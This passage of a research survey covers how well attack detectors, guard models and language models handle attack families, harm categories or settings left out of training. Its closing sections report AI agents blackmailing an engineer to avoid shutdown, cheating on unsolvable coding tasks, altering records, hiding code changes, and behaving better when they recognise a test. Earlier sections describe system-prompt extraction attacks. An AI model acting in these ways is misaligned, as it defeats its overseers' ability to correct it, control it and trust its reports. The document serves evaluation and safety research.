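where $B$ is the set of benign calibration items, $s_{-i}(x)$ is the score that the held-out system gives item $x$, and $Q_{1-b}$ is the value that a share $1-b$ of those scores do not exceed. The control gets its own threshold by the same rule. The tester then measures the false-positive rate again on fresh benign items, because it will not match the target exactly. In the web-attack study it came out between 4.5% and 5.3% for the main detectors.

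The false-positive rate should match real use, since a detector can do well at one rate and fail at another. The ModernBERT run that caught 81% of withheld path traversal attacks at a 5% rate caught 6% at 0.1%. Low rates also require many benign items. With 10,000 of them, the threshold for a 0.1% rate depends on the ten highest scores, so Kisielewicz and colleagues used all 73,491 of their benign calibration requests for that test.

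### Unforeseen Attack Robustness

An early way of correcting for difficulty came from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has distorted to make a classifier fail. In 2019, researchers from OpenAI and three universities proposed a metric called Unforeseen Attack Robustness, or UAR. For an attack $A$ that the model never trained on, it is

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k, M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}$$

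Here $\mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k, M)$ is the accuracy of model $M$ under attack $A$ at distortion size $\varepsilon_k$. $\mathrm{ATA}$, or adversarial training accuracy, is the best accuracy the researchers obtained at that size by training on the attack itself. A score near 100 means the model does about as well as models trained on that attack.

The six sizes serve much the same purpose as a fixed false-positive rate. One model seemed to resist an unfamiliar image-warping attack, but only while the distortions were small, so testing at a single, mild size would have hidden the failure.

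The researchers averaged UAR over six attacks, including simulated fog and snow, and advised against training on any of them. An ordinary model averaged 14.0, and the best model trained on a single standard attack averaged 50.7. Doubling the strength of one standard attack in training raised a model's score on that attack from 82.6 to 89.1 but lowered its average on the six unfamiliar attacks from 42.2 to 37.5, a decline that testing on the known attack alone would have missed.

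UAR divides the score on a withheld family by the score when that family is known, while the held-out gap is the difference between the two. ModernBERT's ratio on path traversal is 100 × 55.4 / 99.8, or about 56. Ratios make hard and easy attacks easier to compare, but they can make a weak detector look good. A detector with a recall of 0.19 on a withheld family and 0.20 when the family is known has a ratio of 95, yet it misses about four in five attacks. The raw held-out score should therefore appear beside either measure.

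Under UAR, unlike the gap, a larger network may also score higher because it is a better classifier overall, even if it has no special ability to handle new attacks. This can happen because UAR takes its reference accuracies from one fixed network design per dataset, so that other researchers can use them without training their own controls.

Later work widened the set of attacks. *Position* (2024), a paper on resilience to adversarial examples, describes a set of 18 attacks by Kaufmann and colleagues, along with a metric that combines the results and a ranking of existing defences. It also describes one technique that improves accuracy under unforeseen attacks but lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Most of this research still concerned distortions too small to see, and researchers knew little about which other attacks a given defence would withstand.

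## How do attack detectors perform on a family they were not trained on?

Trained attack detectors catch some withheld families almost as well as known ones but miss most attacks from others. In the web-attack study by Kisielewicz and colleagues, ModernBERT sent 98% of withheld cross-site scripting attacks for review but only 56% of withheld path traversal attacks. When both families were in the training data, it caught nearly all of each, so an operator could not have predicted the difference from the model's results on known attacks.

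### Seven families of web attack

The researchers took their harmless traffic from a public recording of browsing on 692 real websites, including signing up, searching, filling shopping carts and uploading files. They put each attack payload into one of these requests, in place of a value such as a search term. This removed the benchmark's template shortcut. A classifier given everything except the values now did no better than chance (AUROC 0.496).

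For each fold, they trained three detectors on the six remaining families. One was ModernBERT. Another was a fine-tuned (further trained) version of Laya, a model with 421 million parameters that answers typed questions with a probability. The third was a much cruder n-gram model, which weighs only the 50,000 most common runs of three to five characters.

The comparison also included two systems that do not learn from attacks. The OWASP Core Rule Set is a public collection of hand-written rules, each of which adds points to a request's score when it matches. The anomaly baseline learns the usual length and characters of each parameter's value from harmless requests, then scores requests by how far they differ from that pattern.

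The table shows the percentage of each withheld family that each system sent for review when it could send no more than about 5% of harmless traffic. ModernBERT's figures are averages of three training runs.

| Withheld family | Test attacks | ModernBERT | Fine-tuned Laya | n-gram model | Rule set | Anomaly baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 2,858 | 56 | 32 | 3 | 86 | 46 |
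| Cross-site scripting | 2,839 | 98 | 94 | 88 | 100 | 63 |
| Command execution | 1,162 | 98 | 97 | 86 | 95 | 56 |
| SQL injection | 427 | 94 | 93 | 68 | 81 | 55 |
| Log4Shell | 104 | 82 | 98 | 36 | 100 | 60 |
| XML external entities (XML that makes a server fetch a file) | 35 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 97 | 94 |
| Shellshock | 23 | 100 | 100 | 91 | 87 | 70 |

The models detected path traversal well when it was included in their training. When it was held out, recall on the same requests fell by about 44 points for ModernBERT and 95 for the n-gram model. Fine-tuned Laya's recall fell by 68 points, from 99.3% to 31.1%.

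A good result on one unfamiliar family is also a poor guide to results on another. Laya did better than ModernBERT on Log4Shell and much worse on traversal, but the researchers trained it only once per fold, and another run might have given different results.

### Why path traversal is different

Most of the other families insert code, such as a script or a database command. A traversal payload is a file path, so it has less in common with them. For example, an escaped parenthesis (written as a percent sign and two digits) appears in 67% to 100% of the payloads for cross-site scripting, command execution, SQL injection and Shellshock, but in only 0.2% of harmless requests and in no traversal payload.

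The n-gram model relied heavily on such escapes, so its recall fell when Kisielewicz and colleagues decoded the requests and retrained it. Recall dropped from 88% to 15% on withheld cross-site scripting and from 86% to 14% on withheld command execution. The model's earlier high scores on those two families came mostly from the way the benchmark's software escaped characters.

ModernBERT did not depend on the encoding in this way. When trained on decoded requests, it still sent 99.8% of withheld cross-site scripting and 97.8% of withheld command execution for review. It must have learned something more general about those attacks, but this did not extend to file paths, since it missed traversal about as confidently as before.

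Some of the traversal payloads that ModernBERT missed disguise the path with unusual encodings, while others use the standard sequence of dots and slashes. ModernBERT was most confidently wrong about the plain ones. It gave 76% of them a probability below 0.05 of being attacks, compared with 34% to 69% for the disguised forms. The unusual encodings may have looked more like the attacks it was trained on.

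ModernBERT learned to separate known attacks from harmless traffic, and that task doesn't teach a model to treat unfamiliar strings as suspicious. A detector that did so could have caught these attacks by the plain sequence alone, because no harmless value in the training data contained it, even after decoding.

The size of the loss also depends on the harmless traffic. The researchers repeated the test using synthetic requests to a single web shop, from a 2010 dataset, as the harmless class. ModernBERT caught 83% of withheld traversal attacks and the n-gram model caught 48%. Traversal was still the worst family for both, but a tester who had used only the web shop data would have reported a much smaller loss.

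### Confident misses

If a detector misses an attack but rates it as uncertain, an analyst still has a reason to look again. Kisielewicz and colleagues call a miss confident if the detector puts the probability that the request is an attack below 0.05, with attacks and harmless requests weighted equally. By the detector's estimate, the evidence then favours the request being harmless by more than 19 to 1.

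Over ten training runs, ModernBERT confidently missed between 37% and 60% of withheld traversal attacks. The share ranged from 12% to 51% over seven runs on Log4Shell and averaged about 3% for cross-site scripting. Fine-tuned Laya confidently missed 76% of traversal attacks.

The way developers calibrate a detector helps to explain these misses. Calibration compares raw scores with what the items turned out to be, so that of all the items given a probability of 0.2, about a fifth are attacks. With both classes weighted equally, the right probability for a score $s$ is

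$$p(s) = \frac{f_K(s)}{f_K(s) + f_B(s)}$$

where $f_K(s)$ is the share of known-family attacks that score near $s$, and $f_B(s)$ is the share of harmless requests that do. The withheld family appears nowhere in this formula.

In a hypothetical example, 2% of harmless requests get scores in a middle band, but only 0.04% of known attacks do, because the detector scores nearly all known attacks far higher. The calibrated probability that a request in that band is an attack is 0.0004 / 0.0204, or about 2%. If half the attacks from a new family fall in the same band, the right probability for that family would be 0.5 / 0.52, or about 96%, but the detector still reports 2%. Better separation of known attacks from harmless traffic makes this error worse, because fewer known attacks fall in the middle band and the detector therefore reports a lower probability of attack for any request there.

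Training had already produced false confidence before calibration. ModernBERT's uncalibrated probabilities were below 0.05 for 30% of withheld attacks, averaged over the three largest families. Calibrating on the known families reduced this to 21% but did not eliminate it. The operator could not have noticed the problem from the calibration data, because the average error in the calibrated probabilities was about 0.01 on known families and 0.22 on withheld ones.

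The researchers used Platt scaling, which fits a smooth S-shaped curve from scores to probabilities, and then tried two other methods. Wherever these kept the trained detectors calibrated on known families, the detectors still confidently missed between 20% and 33% of withheld attacks. To check whether a few much-copied payloads had caused the result, the researchers resampled groups of near-identical payloads instead of single requests. The estimate for ModernBERT became less precise, but the increase in confident misses remained at about 19 to 23 percentage points.

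A detector can rank an attack fairly high and still give it a tiny probability. In ModernBERT's three main runs on traversal, the top-scoring 5% of harmless requests began at a probability of only 0.023 to 0.031. The model therefore flagged between 9% and 14% of traversal attacks for review while giving them a probability below 0.05. An operator who ranks requests and reviews the top few percent would catch these attacks, but one who reviews only requests above 0.5 would miss them. An analyst who trusted the reported probability might also dismiss them.

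Two remedies helped only a little. Averaging the probabilities from all ten runs raised recall on traversal to 75%, which is better than most single runs but below the best, at 81%. The average still gave 38% of the attacks a probability below 0.05. The other remedy was a novelty score, which measures how far ModernBERT's internal representation of a request lies from the centre of each class it trained on. Used alongside the attack probability within the same 5% limit, the score raised recall on traversal from 81% to 87% in the best run but lowered it on Log4Shell from 96% to 92%. Alone, it caught only 43% of withheld command execution and 22% of Shellshock, because the model's representation did not place most of these attacks far from familiar traffic.

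### Systems that learn from no attacks

Withholding a family does not affect the rule set or the anomaly baseline, since neither trains on attacks. The rule set caught 86% of path traversal attacks, well above all three trained detectors. But the people who wrote its rules knew about path traversal, so this score does not measure how well the rules would handle a new kind of attack.

Kisielewicz and colleagues ran a fairer test using the June 2021 release of the rules, from six months before Log4Shell was disclosed. That release had no rule for Log4Shell, but a rule against a kind of shell expression happened to match the same punctuation. With standard settings, the release blocked every Log4Shell payload sent in a parameter, along with 2.4% of harmless requests. It blocked 2% of the Log4Shell payloads sent in request headers, which the rule does not check.

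Rules usually generalise even less well. Sarhan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Snort, a rule-based system for network traffic, detected 17% of 183 attacks that its rules were not written to detect.

Stricter rules don't solve the problem when the number of reviews is limited. The Core Rule Set has four levels of strictness, and at the strictest it caught only 17% of traversal attacks, because the additional rules also match ordinary requests, which use up the 5% review limit.

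The anomaly baseline comes closest to a system with no knowledge of attacks. It caught less than ModernBERT in every family, but its results on the three largest varied less, from 46% to 63%. When analysts could review only 0.1% of harmless traffic, the baseline caught more traversal attacks (32%, against 6% for ModernBERT's best run) but fewer command execution attacks (33%, against 94% for ModernBERT). An operator who worries about attacks unlike any in the training data might run both, although the two would have to share the analysts' limited review capacity.

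Published results for detectors trained only on harmless traffic can look better than this. Sarhan and colleagues mention one that reached 75% to 98% accuracy on attacks in a 2017 dataset. They add that nobody had measured its false alarms, the usual weakness of this approach.

A stronger reviewer placed behind a trained detector cannot catch attacks that the detector doesn't pass on. The web-attack study tested this setup with Jev, one of the zero-shot models, as the second stage. When the first stage passed on the fifth of traffic it ranked highest, the whole pipeline caught 97% of withheld traversal attacks with the rule set as the first stage, 79% with ModernBERT, and 19% with the n-gram model.

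### Intrusions in network traffic

The same unevenness appeared five years earlier in network security. In 2021, Sarhan and colleagues withheld each of nine attack classes from detectors that read numerical summaries of connections in a simulated network. They removed addresses, ports and timestamps so that the detectors could not learn which machines had launched the attacks.

They also used two sets of features for the same recorded traffic. One came with the original dataset, and the other used NetFlow, a common format for summarising connections. The table gives the percentage of each withheld class detected with each set by a random forest, which takes a vote among 50 decision trees.

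| Withheld class | Original features | NetFlow features |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzers (floods of random input) | 14.8 | 51.3 |
| Generic | 59.1 | 99.1 |
| Exploits | 94.4 | 59.3 |
| Analysis | 81.4 | 88.0 |
| Reconnaissance | 89.1 | 99.6 |
| Shellcode | 90.8 | 95.9 |
| Denial of service | 96.9 | 93.7 |
| Backdoor | 99.6 | 99.5 |
| Worms | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Mean | 80.7 | 87.4 |

The NetFlow features raised the mean by about seven points, but recall rose by 40 points on withheld "Generic" attacks and fell by 35 on withheld exploits. The attacks were the same in both columns, so how new a family is to a detector depends partly on which features the detector uses.

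The type of model also matters. A small neural network caught 95.9% of withheld Generic attacks with the original features, while the random forest caught 59.1%. Both caught all of them when the class was in training, so an ordinary test would not have shown this difference. Like the random forest, the neural network did poorly on fuzzers, catching 20.1% with the original features and 76.2% with NetFlow.

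The experiment did not hold the false-positive rate fixed, which makes the worst results hard to interpret. With the original features, the random forest wrongly flagged 0.06% of harmless connections when fuzzers were withheld, and between 0.33% and 0.38% when any other class was withheld. In effect, it applied a stricter threshold to fuzzers than to any other class. A looser threshold would have caught more fuzzers, but how many more cannot be calculated from the published rates.

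To explain the low scores, the researchers measured how far the feature values of each withheld class lay from those in training. They used the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of shifting that would turn one distribution into another. The classes with low detection rates had clearly more distinctive distributions. This fits the web-attack results, where traversal had the least in common with the other families. But the measurement requires examples of the withheld class, so a developer cannot use it to predict performance on an attack that nobody has recorded. It also compares a training set that lacks the class with a test set that contains it, so a class can raise the distance just by having many examples.

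Sarhan and colleagues suggest using such results to improve a model's settings and architecture, which would turn the nine classes into validation data.

### A near-perfect result

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGuard, a detector for attempts to make a chatbot reveal its system prompt. AdvGuard did unusually well on four withheld attack families, averaging 99.98% recall with no false positives.

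AdvGuard first uses a classifier to check each query by itself and block obvious attempts. It then links each remaining query to the most similar earlier one in the session, provided the two are similar enough, so a user who keeps rewording a request builds up a cluster of linked queries. A statistical test picks out unusually heavy clusters. Finally, a graph neural network classifies each of these as an attack or not, using only the shape of the cluster and the strength of its links, not the text.

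The four families are published attack methods: one based on repeated paraphrasing, one on mathematical optimisation, one on an AI agent that learns to attack, and one on random mutation of prompts. In each fold, the researchers excluded one method from training and validation. They trained on about 8,000 graphs and tested on about 2,000, half of them attacks. AdvGuard detected every attack from three of the methods and 99.90% of those from the fourth.

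The difficulty of this test depends on how much the four families differ, and their text differs a great deal. The researchers ran PromptGuard 2, a public detector that judges one query at a time, on mixed traffic. It caught roughly 95% of the paraphrasing attacks, 57% of the optimised ones and 35% of those from the AI agent. Some of these families would probably be hard to learn from the others for a detector that relies on wording.

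The four families may be nearly alike as graphs, since they all send many related queries and AdvGuard measures this repetition. If so, withholding one family from training removes little information, because the network can still learn from the other three what a cluster of reworded queries looks like.

This can reasonably be seen as a strength. If an attacker has to keep rephrasing to extract a prompt, a detector that recognises rephrasing should also catch methods not yet invented. But Nayan and colleagues note that some direct attacks succeed in a single turn and that repeated attacks need not resemble one another. None of the four families consists of such attacks, so the 99.98% applies to new methods that also rely on repeated rephrasing. Withholding a family of single-turn or dissimilar attacks would make a harder fold.

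Other results in the paper suggest that the graph network had an easy task. In a separate test on ordinary conversations mixed with attacks, the two earlier stages together reached 100% recall, and one of them is a statistical test that needs no attack examples. The network then reduced false alarms, for example from 6.7% to 3.2% on one set of conversations. In another comparison, however, a simpler model that received summary numbers without the links averaged 40% accuracy, against nearly 100% for the full network, which implies that the shape of a cluster matters. But 40% is worse than random guessing would achieve on two equally common classes, so something may have been wrong with the simpler model.

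The paper also lacks a control for the held-out score. On mixed traffic, with all four families known, AdvGuard's recall ranged from 91.1% to 100% and its false-positive rate reached 3.4%. The withheld families scored as well as known ones or better, but the two tests were not equally difficult, since the mixed-traffic test counts single queries and the held-out test counts whole graphs. To measure how much withholding a family changes the score, the researchers would need to test a network trained on all four families on the same graphs.

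An older dataset gives a clearer example of an easy test. Kisielewicz and colleagues repeated their experiment on web attacks from a 2007 research contest, withholding each of six families in turn. ModernBERT caught at least 83% of each family, and even the n-gram model caught at least 79%, including the traversal attacks it had almost entirely missed in the main experiment. The detectors did well because of a quirk in the data. In four of the six families, between 70% and 99% of the attacks contained three or more encoded spaces in a row, compared with 0.1% of harmless requests. A detector could learn this pattern from any of those four families and use it to catch attacks in the others.

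Repeated probing is a far better clue than a row of spaces because it is part of how the attacks work. In both cases, though, the withheld family shared its most useful feature with the families left in training. An easy way to check for this is to run a crude detector through the same folds. If it also scores well, the families probably share something simple, and the tester should identify it before concluding that the better detector generalises.

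### Whether more families in training would help

These three studies don't show whether training on more kinds of attack prepares a detector for a new kind. Each study changes which family is held out but keeps the number of families used for training constant. The detectors trained on six families of web attack in one study, eight classes of network attack in another and three methods of prompt extraction in the third. Comparing the studies with one another wouldn't answer the question either, because they differ in almost everything else.

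The nearest evidence comes from Kisielewicz and colleagues, who added exploits from 2015 to 2024 to the seven web-attack families in the training data and tested on exploits from 2025 and 2026. The n-gram model's recall rose from 34% to 94%. None of the seven families covers authentication bypasses, which let an attacker in without valid credentials. ModernBERT's recall on these attacks rose from 17% to 94%.

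These gains are large, but the older exploits also included authentication bypasses. The experiment therefore filled a gap in the training data and did not test whether more varied data helps with a kind of attack that is still missing from it. Much of the gain also came from recognising the format of the scanning tool behind both sets of exploits, since the retrained detectors flagged many harmless requests in that format. For one class of attack, the n-gram model had partly learned the web address that the tool uses for its callbacks. Replacing that address cut recall on the class from 94% to 63%.

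A proper experiment would fix the withheld family and train on every combination of the others, from one family up to all six. That makes 63 combinations for each withheld family and 441 for all seven, or 1,323 training runs with three seeds each. A tester could save time by sampling a few combinations of each size. The total number of attack examples would have to stay the same, because otherwise a detector trained on six families would also have more data than one trained on two. This is difficult with these collections, which have 3,000 cross-site scripting payloads and only 24 for Shellshock.

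## How do guard models and language models handle harm categories left out of safety training?

Guard models can catch kinds of harmful request withheld from training almost as well as those they were trained on, but they may miss much of a category that doesn't closely resemble any in training. Researchers have run few such tests on guard models. Tests on language models are harder to interpret because a language model's behavior is harder to score than a guard model's flags.

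### Four topics withheld from a guard model

Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, ran a simple version of the test. Their guard model, LEG, labels a prompt as safe or unsafe and highlights the words behind the decision. They trained it on WildGuardMix, a public collection that sorts unsafe prompts into 16 risk topics. They then removed four randomly chosen topics from the training data, all at once, and trained a second model on the rest. The table gives each model's F1 score as a percentage.

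| Topic | Topic in training | Topic held out | Held-out gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 | 25.1 |
| False information and disinformation campaigns | 98.9 | 98.9 | 0.0 |
| Fraud and help with illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 | 1.0 |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 | −1.3 |

The copyright result may be worse than it looks. Islam and Surdeanu call the 62.2% "accuracy" in their text, but their table gives it as F1. WildGuardMix assigns topics only to unsafe prompts, so each topic's test set probably contains no safe ones. Every flag is then correct, and F1 depends only on the recall $r$:

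$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{1+r}, \qquad r = \frac{F_1}{2 - F_1}$$

An F1 of 62.2% then means a recall of about 45%, down from 77% when copyright was in training. If the figure is actually accuracy, recall on the withheld topic was 62%. Islam and Surdeanu consider the score reasonable for an unseen topic, but an operator who had to block these requests would miss about 38% to 55% of them.

The researchers conclude that LEG learned general signals of unsafe content instead of memorising each topic's vocabulary. The three small gaps fit that conclusion, but they could also be small because closely related topics stayed in training. When the researchers withheld disinformation, they kept a separate topic in training that covered causing material harm by spreading misinformation. Cyberattacks and requests for private information overlap with fraud, and hate speech overlaps with violence. Copyright has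 no closely related topic. A request for the full text of a novel doesn't sound dangerous and is a violation only because of who owns the book. WildGuardMix also mixes plain requests with jailbreak attempts, so a model could flag some prompts on withheld topics by their style.

The paper also tests LEG on harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The results show that LEG's use of context depends on its training data. The 86-million-parameter version wrongly flagged 5.6% of these prompts after training on WildGuardMix and 40% after training on AEGIS2.0. The paper doesn't give this rate for the model trained without the four topics, so that model's perfect score on violence could come partly from flagging prompts more often in general.

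Research on the internals of language models suggests that they have both general and category-specific signals of harm. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) took a model's internal representation of each harm category and subtracted the part it shared with harm in general. The remainder could still mark content as harmful and make a model refuse. If guard models work similarly, withholding a category from training would remove its specific signal and leave the general one, which may be enough to detect violence but too weak to detect copyright violations. This is only a plausible explanation, because the study covered just three language models of similar size, and LEG is a much smaller model of another type.

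### Removing a category from the rules instead

Some guard models receive a list of harm categories with each item they check. A tester can delete a category from the list and leave its examples in the training data. In *ProGuard*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a guard model for text and images this way, deleting a random half of the categories from each list. For each unsafe item, the model had to decide whether any remaining category fitted and, if none did, propose a name for the missing one. A program scored each name from 0 to 100 by how close it was in meaning to synonyms of the true category.

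The table shows averages over seven sets of test items, with the lowest and highest results in brackets.

| Model | Detecting that no category fits (F1, %) | Naming the missing category (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| ProGuard, 7 billion parameters | 62.3 (56.9–67.9) | 21.4 (6.0–32.6) |
| ProGuard, 3 billion parameters | 49.4 (39.2–55.4) | 20.9 (5.3–32.9) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.0 (31.7–57.1) | 1.5 (0.0–8.9) |
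| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.4 (15.0–43.2) | 13.0 (4.4–36.5) |

ProGuard did better than the two commercial models, but a model that always answers "none fits" might have done as well. If a share $p$ of the items belongs to deleted categories, such a model has a recall of 1 and a precision of $p$, so its F1 is $2p/(1+p)$. If half of the items belong to deleted categories, its F1 is 66.7%, which is above ProGuard's average. The share varies with the categories deleted, and without knowing it, we can't tell how much skill a score of 62% represents.

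ProGuard had also been trained on this exact task. The researchers deleted categories at random and rewarded the model for detecting the omission and suggesting a suitable name for the missing category. The commercial models had no such training and tended to force items into the remaining categories. Some of the test lists came from other datasets and used new wording and synonyms, but they covered familiar hazards such as violence and hate speech. The test therefore shows how well a model handles an incomplete list, but it doesn't show that the model would recognise a hazard missing from its training. Handling an incomplete list is still useful to an operator, because a "none fits" answer can alert a reviewer to a gap in the policy.

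Withholding examples and withholding rules are separate choices, and each combination answers a different question.

| | Rules at test time describe the hazard | Rules at test time omit the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| **Training included examples** | Does the model apply a familiar rule? | Can it tell that the rules are incomplete? (ProGuard) |
| **Training had no examples** | Can it apply a description of something new? | Can it recognise the hazard unaided? (LEG, which reads no rules) |

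### Guard models that read a written policy

A growing number of guard models take the operator's policy as input each time they check an item. One is Shieldstral, which answers questions that operators write. Another is Roblox Guard 1.0, which Nandwana, Lim and colleagues built for the games platform Roblox and describe in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025). They trained it on 384,233 examples from several sources and kept each source's own categories, so that the model would learn to work from whatever list of categories it was given.

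An operator can describe a new hazard to such a model. A test that includes the description measures how well the model uses it, not whether the model would have recognised the hazard without help. Even the model's use of the description is hard to measure if the policy influenced the training data, as it did at Roblox.

Roblox Guard reached an F1 of 79.6% on a benchmark built from Roblox's own policy. GPT-4o scored 66.3%, and five other guard models scored between 3.5% and 55.5%. Nandwana and colleagues see this as evidence that their model adapts to specialised policies. However, they had used a language model to write training prompts from the policy's categories and definitions. A version trained without this synthetic data scored 20.3%.

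The second score is closer to a held-out test, but it probably exaggerates the effect of not knowing the policy. The synthetic data made up 45% of the training set, so the reduced model was also trained on far less data. Its F1 on OpenAI's general moderation benchmark fell from 70.3% to 49.2%, and on another benchmark it produced no valid answers. Some of its failures on the Roblox benchmark may therefore have been badly formed answers.

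The benchmark also barely tests Roblox's most unusual rules. It contains 892 violations, but seven of its categories, including paid random items and requests for donations, have five examples or fewer, so a guard model could fail on all seven with little effect on its overall score.

A better test would remove a hazard $h$ from all the training data, including any synthetic data derived from the policy, and then run the refitted model $f_{-h}$ twice on the same items. With $P_{+h}$ for the policy that describes the hazard and $P_{-h}$ for the one that omits it, the value of the description is

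$$V_h = M(f_{-h}, F_h \mid P_{+h}) - M(f_{-h}, F_h \mid P_{-h})$$

The second term alone measures unaided recognition. The tester would also need harmless items on the same subject, since a new rule about donations might lead the model to flag every mention of charity.

Operators can't write a rule for a hazard until someone discovers it. A guard model that takes a written policy as input is therefore most useful soon after the discovery, when operators can write a rule but have not yet collected enough examples to retrain a detector.

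### Why refusals are not enough

A model that refuses everything scores well if only its refusals of harmful requests count, and on withheld topics a model may have learned little more than to avoid anything unfamiliar. A fairer score for a topic $h$ subtracts the refusal rate on benign requests from the rate on harmful ones:

$$S_h = R(\text{harmful}_h) - R(\text{benign}_h)$$

A model that refuses everything or answers everything scores 0. The benign requests have to be on the same topic as the harmful ones. Suppose a developer leaves copyright out of safety training, and the model then refuses 95% of requests for pirated books and 90% of questions about how copyright law works. Its score is only 0.05, the difference between the two rates. Benign requests about cooking or travel would not have revealed the problem, because the model might answer all of them.

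*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of language models that can use tools, reports that GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 went ahead with a tool call on 21% to 44% of harmful requests and 93% to 99% of benign requests for a summary. The models clearly distinguished between the two, which the rates for harmful requests alone would not have shown.

The same study trained other models to refuse, using 80 harmful requests with refusals and 80 benign ones with ordinary answers. The refusals rotated through only eight short texts. It tested the models on 296 harmful behaviours absent from training, but it split the training and test sets by behaviour, not category, so a test item could closely resemble a training item. A good result would therefore show that refusal extends to new requests, but not necessarily to a new kind of harm.

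Refitting a model can also damage it in ways that look like safety. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that some fine-tuned models gave incoherent answers to dangerous questions, and that automatic graders were unreliable at judging the safety of these answers. The tester should therefore check in each fold that the refitted model can still do ordinary tasks.

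### Safe conduct in domains left out of training

Developers want a language model to refuse harmful requests and also to be honest, accept correction and avoid cheating, including in situations its training never covered. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* by withholding whole domains from training.

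They wrote synthetic conversations that called for 15 good traits, such as truthfulness and fairness, in 12 domains, including health, law and engineering. Each came with criteria for a good answer, and the model earned rewards for meeting them. These conversations made up 5% of the final training. A baseline model received the same amount of training, all on standard data.

In one experiment, the researchers left health and science out of the 5%. The model still improved on the baseline across 10 health and mental health evaluations, and its gains were similar to those of a model whose 5% covered every domain, so the held-out gap was small. Refusing would not have produced these gains, because several of the evaluations reward accurate and useful medical answers.

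The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse, using only health conversations for the 5% and testing on other subjects. This model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, and the average gain across all 19 was 11.3 percentage points. Fourteen of the gains and one of the losses were statistically significant. The largest reported gain was on coding tasks that cannot be solved honestly, where the share of runs without cheating rose from 13.6% to 40%. This transfer is impressive because advice about medicines has little in common with passing a software test, but the model still cheated in most runs.

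In a control experiment, the researchers trained another model on the full set of conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness instead of the good traits. It did not improve significantly on any of 10 representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for the traits improved on seven. So training on the conversations was not enough to produce the gains without rewards for the traits.

These results do not show how a model behaves when a domain is missing from all of its training. The researchers withheld health only from the 5%, and the standard data may have contained plenty of it, as pretraining surely did. They also withheld a domain rather than a kind of misconduct, so a model that learns to admit uncertainty in legal and business conversations has already learned the behaviour it needs for medical ones. A harder test would remove every example about accepting correction, in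 all domains, and then measure that trait. The error bars reflect variation between test items, not between training runs.

### When the setting is new

A model can also face a familiar kind of hazard in an unfamiliar setting. Anthropic's safety training for its Claude 4 models consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. Anthropic then tested the models as agents that could act on their own, in staged scenarios where misconduct would help the agent reach its goal. In one scenario, the agent could avoid a shutdown by blackmailing an engineer. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of cases, according to *Teaching Claude why* (2026), Anthropic's summary of its later work on the problem.

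In *Teaching Claude Why*, the full account, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure largely to the gap in safety training. To test this, they added tool definitions and more varied instructions to some of the training chats. Although the tools were of no use in those chats, the model's behavior in the staged scenarios improved faster. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites a similar case, in which standard training on human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat but not in agent tasks. A good score on a withheld chat topic is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will act with tools.

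Kutasov and colleagues also compared training data that resembled the test with data that did not. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the staged scenarios. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. When the AI in those examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much data, it fell to about 1%.

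The researchers reached about the same rate of misbehaviour by training on 3 million tokens (word fragments) of chats in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, compared with about 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated audit of its behaviour. The researchers warn that training on near-copies of the test can lower the measured rate without making the model much safer elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them.

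The advice data's distance from the test does not fully explain its success. A language model had rewritten each answer to match Anthropic's written principles for Claude, and without that step the rate was 19%. The researchers had also compared many datasets by their scores on the staged scenarios, so the scenarios served as validation data even when no training example resembled them. The broader audit is therefore the better guide. In later work, Anthropic again found AI agents misbehaving in new simulated workplaces, for example by altering records or hiding a change to code.

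Lessons about good conduct don't always carry over to new settings. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, and another on documents about AIs that behave badly. This training came after pretraining and before the models were trained to reason. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the first model chose the better action more often, as expected. In more realistic chats, the two scored about the same on most evaluations, and the model trained on bad behaviour did better on one. In agent tasks, neither differed clearly from a model trained without these documents. These tasks included some of Apollo Research's scheming tests, which measure covert actions such as secretly breaking rules or underperforming on purpose.

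Earlier training can also change what a model learns from the same examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical alignment training could develop different values if they were first trained on documents about different written principles. Results from a held-out test of conduct therefore apply to the whole course of training, so a developer who reuses only the last stage may not get the same behaviour.

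### When a model can tell that it is being tested

A model may behave well in a staged scenario because it recognises the test, a possibility that researchers call evaluation awareness. Suppose it recognises a share $a$ of the scenarios as tests, behaves safely in a share $s_T$ of those, and behaves safely in a share $s_D$ of the rest. Its measured rate of safe conduct is then

$$s = a\,s_T + (1-a)\,s_D$$

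$s_D$ matters most in deployment, where almost nothing is a test. Suppose a model is always safe when it recognises a test and safe 80% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 20% of the scenarios as tests, its measured rate is 84%. If further training raises that share to 90%, the measured rate rises to 98%, even though the model's behaviour in deployment has not changed.

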